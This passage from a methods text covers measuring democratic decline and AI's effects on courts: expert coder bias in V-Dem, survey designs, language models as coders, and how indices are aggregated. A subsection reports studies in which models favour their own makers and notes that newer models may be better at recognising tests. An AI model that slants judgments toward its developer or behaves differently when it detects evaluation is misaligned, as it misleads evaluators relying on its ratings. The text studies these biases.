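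Experts' standards vary with the period they have in mind. V-Dem's historical experts mainly rate the years before 1900, but they also rate about 20 later years that other experts cover. They tend to score those later years higher than the other experts do, probably because they are comparing the countries with an even less democratic past. V-Dem adjusts for this difference. It also found that experts recruited later, who had rated only the years since 2005, might use different reference points from those whose ratings began at 1900. Since 2020 it has asked recruits to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well, and their scores for recent years are now closer to those of the longer-serving experts.

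A more direct check is to have experts rate the same vignettes again. If their thresholds had risen by 0.8, Ada would rate the four imaginary courts 0, 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Bruno would rate them 0, 0, 1 and 2 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Because the descriptions are the same, the lower ratings must come from a change in the experts' thresholds. If the real judiciary had declined and the thresholds had not moved, the vignette ratings would have stayed the same.

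However, repeated vignettes detect only changes in experts' standards, not changes in what experts hear about real countries. If newspapers begin to report every threat to a judge, an expert may believe that threats have increased. The expert's rating of a vignette would not change, because the vignette contains all the facts needed to rate it.

### Little and Meng's challenge

The possibility of a shared shift became a public dispute in 2024. Little and Meng pointed out in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that most evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy came from expert judgement. They looked for the decline in objective indicators, which they defined as facts that several qualified people with the same information would agree on.

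Their main evidence came from elections. Ruling parties should lose less often if leaders are successfully undermining democracy, but they had lost at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats had if anything fallen. Attempts to evade term limits also showed no clear trend. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their permitted time in office in 234 cases, tried to stay on in 60 and succeeded in 34. Evidence on the press was mixed, with more journalists in jail since the early 2000s but fewer murdered since about 2008.

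Little and Meng accept that democracy has declined in particular countries, including Hungary and Venezuela, but argue that the evidence does not establish a large global decline. Even the expert ratings show only a small decline when every country counts equally. The more dramatic statements in V-Dem's reports rely on averages weighted by population, which gives India and China great influence. With the same weighting, Little and Meng's objective index also falls from about 2018, but the fall depends heavily on how they code those two countries.

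They offer two explanations for the gap between experts and facts. One is coder bias that changes over time. In their simplest model,

change in score = real change + change in shared bias

The bias could grow because phones and social media make abuses more visible, because standards rise, or because experts worried about their own country look for similar trouble elsewhere. As evidence, Little and Meng show that press and academic attention to democratic erosion rose steeply, and by far more than even the expert ratings fell.

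Judgement can produce strange results. Polity, a related rating scheme, lowered the United States from 10 to 8 after the 2016 election, a worse score than the country had before women could vote. In 2020, Polity lowered it to 5, the same score as Somalia and Haiti.

The alternative explanation is that leaders have switched to subtler methods, which experts notice but which don't show up in simple factual measures. A government might, for example, steer state advertising to friendly newspapers instead of banning hostile ones. Little and Meng doubt that this explains the whole gap, because leaders who had become better at subtle manipulation should also be winning more elections.

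That argument has a weakness, which Little and Meng partly concede. An unpopular government that would get 45 percent of the vote in a fair election might get 52 percent because it controls television. That result looks the same as an honest win with 52 percent. If governments had become both less popular and more manipulative, the rate at which they lose elections could have stayed level. Little and Meng say they know of no evidence that this happened.

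### How objective are the objective indicators?

Knutsen and colleagues first reply that facts about politics also require judgement. One of Little and Meng's sources is NELDA, a dataset on national elections since 1945. Its coders have to decide, for instance, whether a candidate counts as the ruling party's successor. When two researchers coded the same elections, they agreed in 83 percent of cases on average, with a range of 58 to 98 percent depending on the question. V-Dem publishes its experts' disagreements, but users of a factual dataset may never learn that such decisions were close.

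Even perfect agreement among coders wouldn't make an indicator valid. Knutsen and colleagues imagine a measure that counts a country as democratic if its official name includes the word "democratic". Everyone would code it identically, but it would classify North Korea as a democracy.

They found results almost as odd in the objective index. China scored a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because it had data for only four indicators, all easy to satisfy. Turkey's highest score came in 1980, the year of a military coup. Little and Meng had warned that the index was meant to summarise global trends and was unsuitable for judging single countries, and a constant error in China's score wouldn't distort a trend. But an index that gives China a perfect score can't detect most of the ways in which its politics might become more repressive.

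Missing data could distort the trend. In 43 percent of country-years, the objective index lacks at least a quarter of its indicators. Knutsen and colleagues find that these gaps tend to coincide with declines on V-Dem's index, so the global average would understate backsliding. This is a reason for caution, but the test identifies declines using V-Dem's scores, and the dispute is about whether those scores are biased.

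An objective indicator can also lose its value when people know about it. Researchers used to look for election fraud in the second digits of reported vote totals, because they expected officials who invent numbers to choose some digits too often. Officials who know about the test can randomise the digits. The test then misses more fraud over time, which creates the same false impression of stability that Knutsen and colleagues suspect in other factual measures.

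Another approach combines expert scores with observable facts. Little and Meng point to work by Daniel Weitzel and colleagues, who approximate democracy scores from such facts alone. An evaluator could learn from earlier years which facts went with which expert scores, then predict later scores from the facts. If the experts' actual scores fell below the predictions, the comparison would show the size of the gap, but not whether the experts had become harsher or governments had found methods that the facts don't capture.

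### Looking for pessimism among the experts

Knutsen and colleagues also looked for signs in V-Dem's data that experts had grown more pessimistic. They reasoned that a general shift in mood would lower scores fairly evenly across countries and measures. But between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. Measures of censorship and the repression of civil society fell more often than measures of how officials run elections.

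This is evidence against a large, uniform bias. It is weaker evidence against a small one, because a small shift in thresholds would lower ratings only for countries close to a threshold. If Ada's and Bruno's thresholds had risen by 0.5 instead of 0.8, Ada's rating would have fallen from 3 to 2 and Bruno's would have stayed at 2. The questions on censorship may also leave more room for interpretation than those on election administration, so both explanations predict that ratings on censorship would fall further.

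A second test used V-Dem experts' ability to revise their old ratings. An expert who had come to think those ratings were too generous could lower them. Fewer than 1.4 percent of experts changed a past score in 2019 or later on any of the variables tested, and those who did were not systematically more negative. But revising is optional and takes time, so an expert could apply a stricter standard to this year's events without reopening the ratings for 2010.

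The timing doesn't clearly support the media explanation either. Knutsen and colleagues note that ten-year declines in the scores became more common from about 2000, but the surge in academic articles came years later. Experts and journalists might both have been reacting to real events.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that has surveyed American academics about democracy since 2017, tested whether the most involved experts are the most pessimistic. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) reports that academics who answered many of the group's surveys rated American democracy about the same as those who answered few. In October 2022, academics who didn't use Twitter rated it 65 out of 100 on average, compared with 68 for those who used Twitter but rarely posted about democracy and 66 for those who posted about it every week.

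In 2023 the group worked with Little and Meng to design additional questions about V-Dem. Of the 544 academics who answered, 60 had been invited to code for V-Dem and 44 had done so. Those invited rated democracy higher than the others did for 12 of 13 countries. V-Dem therefore doesn't appear to attract unusually pessimistic political scientists, although too few respondents rated their own country of expertise to compare them separately.

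American experts have also rated their country's democracy about ten points higher than the public has, and they distinguish more sharply between its parts. In mid-2023, the share of experts who thought the United States mostly or fully met a democratic standard ranged from 9 percent, for unbiased electoral districts, to 90 percent, for government statistics free of political influence. Among the public, the range was 15 to 56 percent. Experts who judged everything by a general mood would be unlikely to produce such a wide spread.

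All these comparisons are between groups of people at the same time. If the whole discipline had become stricter, the ratings of frequent and occasional respondents would have shifted together, and Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that their approach might not detect this. Their surveys also began in 2017, by which time the bias that Little and Meng suspect would already have started.

### An experiment on V-Dem's experts

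An experiment can test for a cause directly. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, added a five-minute survey to V-Dem's 2024 round of coding. Of 1,681 eligible experts, 334 completed it. Pessimism was widespread, as Little and Meng had supposed, with 88 percent of respondents saying democracy around the world had declined over the past decade.

The survey asked experts about democracy in their own country, democracy worldwide, and the quality of restaurants in their country. The scale ran from 0 for a substantial decline to 1 for a substantial improvement, with 0.5 for no change. About half of the experts, chosen at random, answered the worldwide question first. If thinking about global decline makes experts gloomier about their own country, this group should have rated its democracy lower. The restaurant question was a placebo, because global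 democracy should have no bearing on restaurants.

| Question about the expert's country | Local questions first | Global question first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The difference was statistically significant for restaurants but not for democracy. Marquardt and colleagues infer that the experts can be put in a worse mood but keep it out of their judgements on the subject they know. This is a reasonable reading, but the data don't establish it, because the two effects did not differ significantly from each other. The worse mood could also have affected every answer, with the sample too small to detect the effect on the answers about democracy.

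The bias may be too small for a survey of this size to detect. The researchers calculated that the survey had only a 34 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05, compared with 87 percent for a difference of 0.10. The results therefore make a large bias unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

A bias in expert ratings can be small on the full scale and still be as large as the trend being measured. Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' opinions with their actual V-Dem ratings, and simulated how the ratings might change with a different mix of opinions. Given the pessimism in the survey, the typical predicted change in a liberal democracy indicator was −0.03, where −1 would be a fall from the top of the scale to the bottom. With equally strong optimism, it was 0.04. They conclude that global pessimism plays a minor role at most, which is true relative to the full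 scale. But the average change in these experts' real ratings from about 2012 to 2023 was also only −0.03. The simulation rests on correlations, so it doesn't show that pessimism caused any of the decline.

The design has two further limits. First, answering one question is a weak treatment for people who have read about democratic decline for years. Anne Meng raised this concern before the survey took place, and Marquardt and colleagues accept that the question gave the experts no new information. Second, both groups had absorbed the same decade of news, so the experiment can't measure how that news affected them. It tests the effect of a momentary reminder, whereas Little and Meng's explanation is about slow change.

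Participation was also voluntary. The researchers found no sign that experts on declining countries, or experts whose ratings had fallen most, were more likely to take part, though experts without a doctorate were less likely to. These checks cover only what V-Dem already knew about its experts, so the 80 percent who didn't take part could still differ from those who did in how easily the news sways them.

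### Experts on AI are more exposed to the same bias

The dispute about V-Dem is unresolved, but the problem is probably worse for experts judging AI's harm to institutions. A V-Dem expert has usually lived in the country and studied its politics for years. An expert who is asked whether AI is damaging a country's courts may never have seen the courts' AI system produce a draft, because the ministry and the company control access to it. Such an expert has to rely heavily on the news, company demonstrations and colleagues' opinions.

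News about a different problem may also influence experts. The invented citations that Charlotin counts are easy to report, but lawyers' failure to check their filings is weak evidence about whether judges in the fictional country sign drafts without reading them. An expert who has read 50 such stories may still find it hard to ignore them.

When many experts read the same stories, asking more of them doesn't help much. Suppose that each expert's rating contains an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.6 and an error shared by everyone with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then

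typical error of the average with 5 experts = √(0.3² + 0.6²/5) = 0.40

typical error of the average with 100 experts = √(0.3² + 0.6²/100) = 0.31

Using twenty times as many experts reduces the error by about a quarter. No number of experts can reduce it below 0.30, although their close agreement would look impressive.

Experts who advise AI companies or hope to use the tools in their own work may all overrate them. Experts' standards for AI also change quickly. A system that invents evidence in 5 percent of drafts might impress an expert in the first year but seem unreliable three years later, once better systems exist. The expert's rating would then fall even if the courts' system and its effect on judges had stayed the same.

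Experts may also notice subtle faults that an indicator misses. A company whose AI drafts court rulings will fix the faults that are easiest to notice, such as citations of cases that don't exist. The drafts may still leave out the losing party's best argument, which only a careful reader of the file would spot. The count of invented citations would then fall while experienced lawyers became more worried. They might have noticed the omissions, or they might be reacting to the news, so an evaluator shouldn't dismiss them as biased because the count fell, or accept their view without checking it.

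As one remedy, Little and Meng suggest asking experts for more factual information. An evaluator would learn more by asking a lawyer how many of the last ten decisions they received failed to answer their client's main argument than by asking for a general impression of whether AI is harming judicial independence. Lawyers can misremember, but the evaluator can check some of their answers against the files.

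### A survey for the invented courts

The evaluator of the invented courts still needs to ask experts about some things directly, because no file records whether judges feel pressure. The survey therefore also has to measure the experts' own biases.

The evaluator recruits 200 judges, lawyers and claimants' advisers, and surveys them before the courts switch the system on and once a year for three years afterwards. The main question asks how often judges in the lower courts decide cases on the law and the facts alone, with five answers from 0 (almost never) to 4 (almost always). The question doesn't mention AI. Four additions help to detect bias:

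| Addition | How it works | What a change or difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated vignettes | Respondents rate the same six imaginary courts every year. | Lower ratings mean that standards have become stricter. |
| Two versions of a vignette | In three of the six, half of the respondents read that a clerk drafts decisions and half that an AI system does. | A gap shows how much the mention of AI alone affects ratings. |
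| Random question order | Half of the respondents first answer a question about AI's effect on courts around the world. | A gap means that thinking about the global story colours local answers. |
| Placebo item | Respondents rate the bus service to their courthouse. | A fall without any cut in services suggests a general change of mood. |

The vignettes need to cover the whole scale. In one, the ministry phones judges about pending cases. In another, judges accept nearly every draft but can explain each decision when a party challenges it. The evaluator changes the names of towns and judges each year so that respondents are less likely to recognise a case and repeat their old answer. Each respondent gets the same version, clerk or AI, every year, because switching versions could look like a change in the respondent's standard.

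A respondent may have good reason to worry more about one system's repeated mistakes than about clerks' varied ones, so a gap between the clerk and AI versions isn't necessarily prejudice. The evaluator should report the gap and not subtract it from the results.

Some experts will drop out over the three years. Their replacements rate all six vignettes and the real courts as they were before the system arrived, much as V-Dem's recruits rate a few past years. Their memories of that time will be imperfect, but the overlapping ratings show whether they are stricter than the experts they replace.

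All respondents also state how many of the courts' decisions they read in the past year and where they get most of their information about the system. If lawyers who read 50 decisions see no change while those who rely on the news report a steep fall, the evaluator has reason to suspect that the news coverage is misleading. Familiarity can also bias answers, because judges who use the system every day may have stopped noticing its faults.

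Suppose that the average rating of the real courts falls from 2.8 to 2.3 over the three years, and the average rating of the vignettes falls from 2.4 to 2.1. Then

change after correcting for stricter standards = (2.3 − 2.8) − (2.1 − 2.4) = −0.2

More than half of the apparent decline came from the respondents. If each of the two changes has a standard error of 0.07 and their errors are independent, the corrected change has a standard error of about 0.10 and a plausible range of roughly −0.4 to 0. The subtraction is also approximate, because the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 3 to 4. A statistical model like V-Dem's, but with thresholds that can move each year, would handle this better.

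The question-order test will be less precise. If answers vary as much as they did among V-Dem's experts, a survey of 200 respondents in two equal groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.11 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly half the distance between adjacent answers. Pooling all four surveys might lower this threshold to 0.06 at best. Finding no significant difference would therefore not prove that the news has no influence, and the evaluator should publish the range of effects consistent with the data.

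To check whether the lawyers have received a distorted picture of the real courts, which the vignettes and question order can't show, the evaluator can give a sample of them real decisions from before and after the system was introduced. The dates are removed, and the lawyers are asked whether each decision answers the losing party's main argument. If they report a decline in the survey but find that the later decisions answer that argument just as often, the news may have misled them, or the harm may lie in something that can't be seen in a written decision, such as a telephone call from the ministry.

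## Using language models as coders

The lawyers who read court decisions for the evaluator charge by the hour and may take weeks to read a few hundred. A language model can read the same decisions in minutes and can also answer V-Dem's questions about every country.

In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) had two models answer 53 V-Dem questions about 171 countries for less than €150. They estimate that human coders would have cost several tens of thousands of euros. Prices have since fallen, and the same 9,063 answers would cost about 22 cents and take nine minutes at the prices and speeds that Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) report for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in *JEV versus LLMs*.

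Evaluators also hope that language models will be less biased than people. Weidmann and colleagues took up the idea because of the dispute over whether V-Dem's experts had become too pessimistic. A language model has no personal stake in a country's politics, but it may have learned biases from the people who wrote its training text, so its neutrality needs testing.

### Coding from documents and from memory

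A language model can code from documents or from memory. To code from documents, it answers a question about a text the evaluator supplies, such as a court decision. To code from memory, it gets only a country's name, a year and a question, and answers from what it learned in training. Anyone can check an answer against a supplied text, but an answer from memory has no identifiable source.

Weidmann and colleagues add that coding tasks differ in how much interpretation they require. Finding the date of a protest in a news report takes almost none, while rating whether opposition parties are independent of the government takes a lot. V-Dem also supplies no documents for that rating, so they regard democracy coding as among the hardest tasks.

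Language models often code documents well. Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated seven published studies with newer models. In one, GPT-6 Luna classified tweets by whether they were about content moderation. Its labels matched the ones two trained annotators had agreed on in 91 percent of cases in an older sample and 84 percent in a sample from 2023.

A model can also have a high match rate and still miss most of the cases it is meant to find. Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, sorted 322 BBC articles by whether they were about conflict and got 82.6 percent right. But it found only 6 of the 53 articles that were about conflict. Labelling every article "not conflict" would have scored 83.5 percent. The harms from AI that evaluators look for are often rare, so they need to know what share of the real cases a model finds.

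Category definitions also affect how language models classify text. Denney and DiGiuseppe had Qwen sort terrorist incidents by type, first with only the category names and then with the database's full definitions. The share of assassinations it classified correctly rose from 28 to 75 percent, but the share of bombings fell from 85 to 73 percent.

### Two models from 2024

Weidmann and colleagues tested coding from memory with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, both from 2024. In each prompt, they gave the model V-Dem's question and answer scale word for word and asked for a country's score in 2023. They listed 54 indicators in their first draft and 53 in the published article, including the independence of high and lower courts.

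GPT-4o's ratings were on average 0.28 points lower than V-Dem's, on scales that typically run from 0 to 3 or 4, and Llama's were 0.5 points higher. GPT-4o's ratings were below the experts' in about 80 percent of countries, and Llama's were above them in 97 percent. Both models' ratings were close to V-Dem's in countries where the human experts agreed with one another, and differed most where the experts disagreed. Experts disagree more about poorer and less democratic countries, where a second opinion would have been most useful, so the models were least reliable for those countries.

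Averaging the two models reduced the gap to about 0.1:

(−0.28 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.11

Averaging the two models worked because their errors had opposite signs, but it barely improved how well their codes tracked V-Dem's across the indicators within a country. Denney and DiGiuseppe recalculated that correlation and found it was 0.64 for the average of the two models and 0.63 for GPT-4o alone. Weidmann and colleagues warn that nobody knows a model's leaning in advance, so an evaluator has to measure it before combining models.

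### Newer models and codes that had changed

In their October 2026 replication, Denney and DiGiuseppe put the same questions about 2023 to GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of text. They also rescored the two older models' answers.

| Model | Average difference from V-Dem | Exact match, all 9,041 codes | Exact match, 877 codes that had changed since 2022 |
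|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | −0.16 | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.17 | 51% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | −0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |

The newer models' codes are closer to V-Dem's on average, and about nine in ten are within one point. But all three models' codes are too pessimistic on average, so averaging them would leave a gap of −0.14, which is larger than the gap for GPT-6 Luna alone. The replication used a mid-tier commercial model and a fairly small open one, both with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so stronger models might do better.

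Every model did much worse on the codes that had changed. On those codes the newer models barely improved on GPT-4o, and JEV only equalled it. These codes matter most for measuring AI's impact, because a coder that is accurate only where nothing changed can't help estimate an effect.

Suppose a lazy coder copies V-Dem's 2022 scores and submits them for 2023. The 8,164 unchanged codes will all be right, so

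exact match, all codes = 8,164 / 9,041 = 90%

exact match, changed codes = 0 / 877 = 0%

The lazy coder, which always reports no change, has higher overall accuracy than every model in the table. Overall accuracy is therefore a very poor measure of whether a coder can detect change.

Even the 38 percent for GPT-6 Luna may overstate its ability to detect change, because it covers only the score for 2023. To report the change correctly, the model would also have to be right about 2022, or be wrong by the same amount in both years. On the other hand, missing some of the 877 changes may matter little, because V-Dem converts a continuous estimate into whole-number codes, so a tiny movement across a boundary counts as a change.

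In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four models score the power of the state and of civil society in 12 countries decade by decade, for about $15 in total. In some countries, the models' scores matched V-Dem's less well on changes between decades than on levels. For France, Claude Opus 4.8's scores for civil society had a rank correlation with V-Dem's of 0.87 for levels but only 0.40 for changes. For the United Kingdom, the figures were 0.70 and 0.21. Human-made indices show the same kind of gap. But in six of the 12 countries, including Iran and the United States, the correlation for civil society was higher for changes than for levels.

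### Remembering the answers

A model's scores may match V-Dem's because it coded the country well or because it saw V-Dem's scores in training. Weidmann and colleagues used the version of V-Dem released after GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 were trained, so neither model could have memorised the 2023 scores, but both could have memorised earlier ones. About 90 percent of the codes didn't change between 2022 and 2023, so a model that simply repeated the 2022 scores would look like a competent expert coder for 2023.

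The newer models have less protection against memorisation, since their developers trained them after the 2023 scores were public. Denney and DiGiuseppe acknowledge that this may favour the newer models in the comparison with GPT-4o. A model that repeats old scores would be weak on changed codes. But changed cases may also be harder to judge, so this weakness doesn't prove memorisation.

A second test by Denney and DiGiuseppe shows how hard it is to separate memorisation from general knowledge of politics. JEV placed European parties on a left–right scale from their names alone. Its placements correlated with manifesto-based scores at 0.62 for parties covered by a well-known expert survey and at 0.47 for parties the survey leaves out. Memorising the survey would produce that gap, but most of the omitted parties come from countries the survey skipped that year, and the model may know less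 about politics there.

Supplying evidence is a better solution than trying to prove that a model has forgotten something. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann propose that a model with web access collect referenced background information and suggest a provisional code, which V-Dem's human coders then verify. V-Dem's experts don't currently record the facts behind their ratings, so the references would be valuable in themselves. The provisional code is riskier because a busy expert may accept it without much thought, and V-Dem would then publish the model's rating as the expert's. V-Dem could measure how much the code influences experts by showing it to only half of them.

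### When AI rates the effects of AI

If the evaluator asks a language model whether AI has harmed the courts, the model may be rating its own maker's product. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models favour the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other models scored how favourable each answer was. They estimated how much more favourable a company's models were about its own controversies than about its rivals', allowing for differences between models and between stories. An estimate of 1 would mean total loyalty, and 0 would mean none.

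The result was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no evidence of loyalty. In the four companies with an effect, the newest models showed the smallest one, which may mean that they are fairer or that they are better at recognising a test.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post that tagged an AI company, then estimated the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2 percent higher when the post tagged its maker, Anthropic. GPT-5.5's didn't change for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9 percent lower for Google.

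Removing company names should help reduce a model's bias towards its own company. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models favoured the job candidate or software associated with their own apparent identity in 20 of 24 tests, and the preference shifted when researchers told a model it was a different one. The models that scored answers for Finke and Casper weren't told which company's model had written them, and they didn't favour their own company's answers. But hiding names can't remove a bias towards AI in general, and Finke and Casper's design wouldn't detect one because it compares companies with one another.

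A model may also overlook mistakes that it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. When a model graded weaker models, it overrated them because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. If the courts' drafting system tends to leave out a certain kind of argument, a similar model that checks its drafts may not notice the omission.

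Adding models to an average helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If every model fails to detect the same missing argument, averaging their scores doesn't correct the error. For the same reason, agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. In a small exploratory test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some of their confident errors, and all four models failed 6 of 46 science questions.

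### Checking a machine coder in the invented courts

The evaluator of the invented courts wants a model to read 10,000 decisions and record whether each one answers the losing party's main argument. The model gets the case file and the relevant statutes along with each decision, because it shouldn't rely on its memory of the law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without web access and found that only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct.

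First, the evaluator randomly draws 300 pairs of closely matched claims, one decided before the courts adopted the AI system and the other after. Two lawyers code every decision independently, without knowing its date or who drafted it, and then settle their disagreements. How often they agree before that shows how much accuracy to reasonably expect from a language model. In one of the tasks that Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated, two people who compared the same pair of survey answers picked the same one only 75 percent of the time.

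The later decisions should postdate the training of every model in the test. The earlier decisions can't, so the evaluator uses ones that the courts never published. The evaluator then removes the vendor's name from the files and separately runs models from at least three developers, excluding the model that the drafting system runs on.

Suppose one model gives these results:

| Lawyers' finding | Pairs | Pairs the model codes correctly |
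|---|---|---|
| Both decisions answer the argument, or neither does | 210 | 189 |
| Only the earlier decision answers it | 75 | 30 |
| Only the later decision answers it | 15 | 6 |

The model is right about 225 of the 300 pairs, or 75 percent. It is right about 90 percent of the unchanged pairs but only 40 percent of the changed ones. If it records no change in any of the pairs it gets wrong, then

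decline according to the lawyers = (75 − 15) / 300 = 20 percentage points

decline according to the model = (30 − 6) / 300 = 8 percentage points

The model misses more than half of the damage, perhaps because it codes fluent reasons as complete. Running it on all 10,000 decisions would produce a very precise but wrong estimate. The evaluator could correct the total with error rates from the lawyers' sample, if they estimate those rates separately for decisions before and after the system was introduced. If the corrected figure is still too uncertain, the money is better spent on more lawyers.

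Sending the lawyers only the decisions where the model's confidence is low would cost less, but this works only if its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. On the V-Dem questions, GPT-6 Luna gave its chosen answers an average probability of 91 percent, but only 52 percent of them matched V-Dem. JEV's probabilities were much closer to its accuracy. The evaluator should therefore have the lawyers review a random sample of decisions, regardless of the model's confidence.

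### Old problems of expert coding in a new form

Machine coding reduces some of the problems of expert coding. One model can rate all 171 countries, so the evaluator no longer has to compare ratings from a strict expert in one country with those from a lenient expert in another. The model may still know some countries much better than others. A model is also more consistent than an individual expert. When Denney and DiGiuseppe sent GPT-6 Luna identical requests twice, 95 to 97 percent of the answers were the same.

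Language models still share sources with expert coders. If a decade of gloomy news and scholarship has made V-Dem's experts too pessimistic, models trained on the same material could be too pessimistic as well. A model that reproduces the decline V-Dem reports therefore can't settle V-Dem's dispute with Little and Meng.

Coder drift, which may be gradual in human experts, occurs in language models only when the evaluator or the company replaces the model. GPT-4o's ratings for 2023 were 0.28 points below V-Dem's, and GPT-6 Luna's were 0.09 below. An evaluator who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Luna between two annual rounds would have recorded a worldwide improvement of 0.19 points even if no country had changed. Keeping the old model avoids this jump, but its training data doesn't cover recent events, so the evaluator must supply documents about them. Alternatively, the new model can recode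 all the years before the switch, which would be impractical with human experts but costs very little with a model.

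## Combining indicators into one score

The evaluator of the invented courts now has results from software tests, case files, expert surveys and language models. A justice minister who asks whether the AI system has done harm will probably want one number. To produce it, the evaluator must convert the results to a common scale, deal with missing data, weight each result, and choose an aggregation rule, the formula that combines the results into an index. Any of these choices can reverse the conclusion, even if everyone agrees on the data.

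Suppose the evaluator focuses on welfare benefit claims and scores three aspects of the courts from 0 to 1, leaving out predictability to keep the arithmetic short.

| Aspect | Before the AI system | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Access to justice | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Judicial independence | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Reasoned decisions | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Claimants get decisions much sooner and the reasons are slightly better, but judges have become far less likely to depart from a bad draft.

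### Converting results to a common scale

Days, percentages and ratings have different units, so the evaluator first converts each to a score between 0 and 1. The usual formula is

score = (result − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

The access score comes from the median wait for a decision, which falls from 200 days to 20. If the evaluator treats 400 days as the worst value and 0 as the best, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.95. If the evaluator treats 800 days as the worst, it rises only from 0.75 to 0.975. The simple average of the three aspects then changes as follows:

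worst value 400 days: 0.667 → 0.683

worst value 800 days: 0.750 → 0.692

The courts improve on the first scale and get worse on the second, although the waits and the judges are the same. The evaluator should therefore set the end points before seeing the results and justify them, for example by citing a legal time limit.

The World Bank's team rescales answers to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest possible answers as end points. As Jiang and colleagues explain, an answer of 2 on a survey scale from 1 to 4 becomes (2 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.33. Many other indices use the worst and best results in their sample, so a country's score can change when another country is added.

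Until its 2025 revision, the Bank's method also fixed the world average of each indicator at zero in every year. If AI had weakened courts by the same amount everywhere, no country's score would have changed. Kaufmann and Kraay, in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2024), a paper on the earlier method, found little evidence of global trends in the sources, so the restriction probably did no harm. But AI reached most countries at about the same time, and evaluators would want to detect an effect common to all of them.

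The revised method lets the world average move and converts each source to the common scale in the same way every year. It reports scores from 0 to 100, where 0 and 100 represent imaginary countries with the worst and best possible results on every globally representative source. The revision removes the main obstacle to seeing a worldwide change, but Kaufmann and Kraay point out that some sources may themselves rate countries relative to one another. Such a source would miss a decline that all countries shared.

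### Dealing with missing data

The simplest way to handle a missing indicator is to average the ones that remain. Transparency International's *Short Methodology Note* describes this approach for the 2025 Corruption Perceptions Index, which draws on 13 sources. A country's score is the average of all the standardised ratings available for it, and a country needs ratings from at least three sources to be scored.

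Averaging the remaining scores is reasonable if the gaps are accidental. But suppose the ministry refuses to let the evaluator test the judges again, so the later independence score is missing. The other two scores average 0.85, whereas all three would have averaged 0.683 if the test had gone ahead. By blocking the test, the ministry has raised the courts' score by 0.167. Publishing a range would be more honest. Independence could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the average could be from 0.567 to 0.900.

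Another option is to reuse the last available result, as the World Bank's team does with sources that don't appear every year. Jiang and colleagues report that scores with and without this step correlate at over 0.99, and that without it, the average standard error for Rule of Law in 2024 would be 5.9 percent larger. They acknowledge that reusing results may smooth out changes from year to year. The gain in precision depends on old answers still being true, which is a poor assumption for AI because a 2023 survey can't cover a system that the courts installed in 2024.

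Gaps between sources' ratings can also create a trend when the mix of sources changes. Hawken and Munck (2011), in *Does the Evaluator Make a Difference?*, sorted corruption ratings into five classes by who did the rating. For the same countries and years, ratings from commercial risk firms averaged 0.35 and those from surveys of the public averaged 0.50, with higher scores meaning less corruption. To simulate a world in which corruption was identical everywhere and never changed, Hawken and Munck replaced each rating with the average for its class, but kept the sources and weights that the World Bank had used for each country and year.

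The world average should have stayed flat, but it rose from 0.382 in 1998 to 0.415 in 2006, which would look like progress against corruption. With Transparency International's sources, it fell from 0.432 in 2002 to 0.402 in 2006.

This test probably exaggerates the problem for the World Bank. The Bank's model puts each source on a common scale before averaging, which removes a source's general strictness. Hawken and Munck's results suggest that they skipped this step. However, the conversion can't remove strictness that varies by region, and Hawken and Munck found that commercial firms were relatively favourable to Western Europe and relatively harsh on Latin America.

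An evaluator of AI could easily create a false trend by changing an index's sources from one year to the next. If the first year's index used only chatbot audits and the second year's added ratings from a more pessimistic group of experts, the score would fall even if neither the chatbots nor the institutions had changed. Calculating the change using only sources available in both years avoids this problem.

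### Choosing weights

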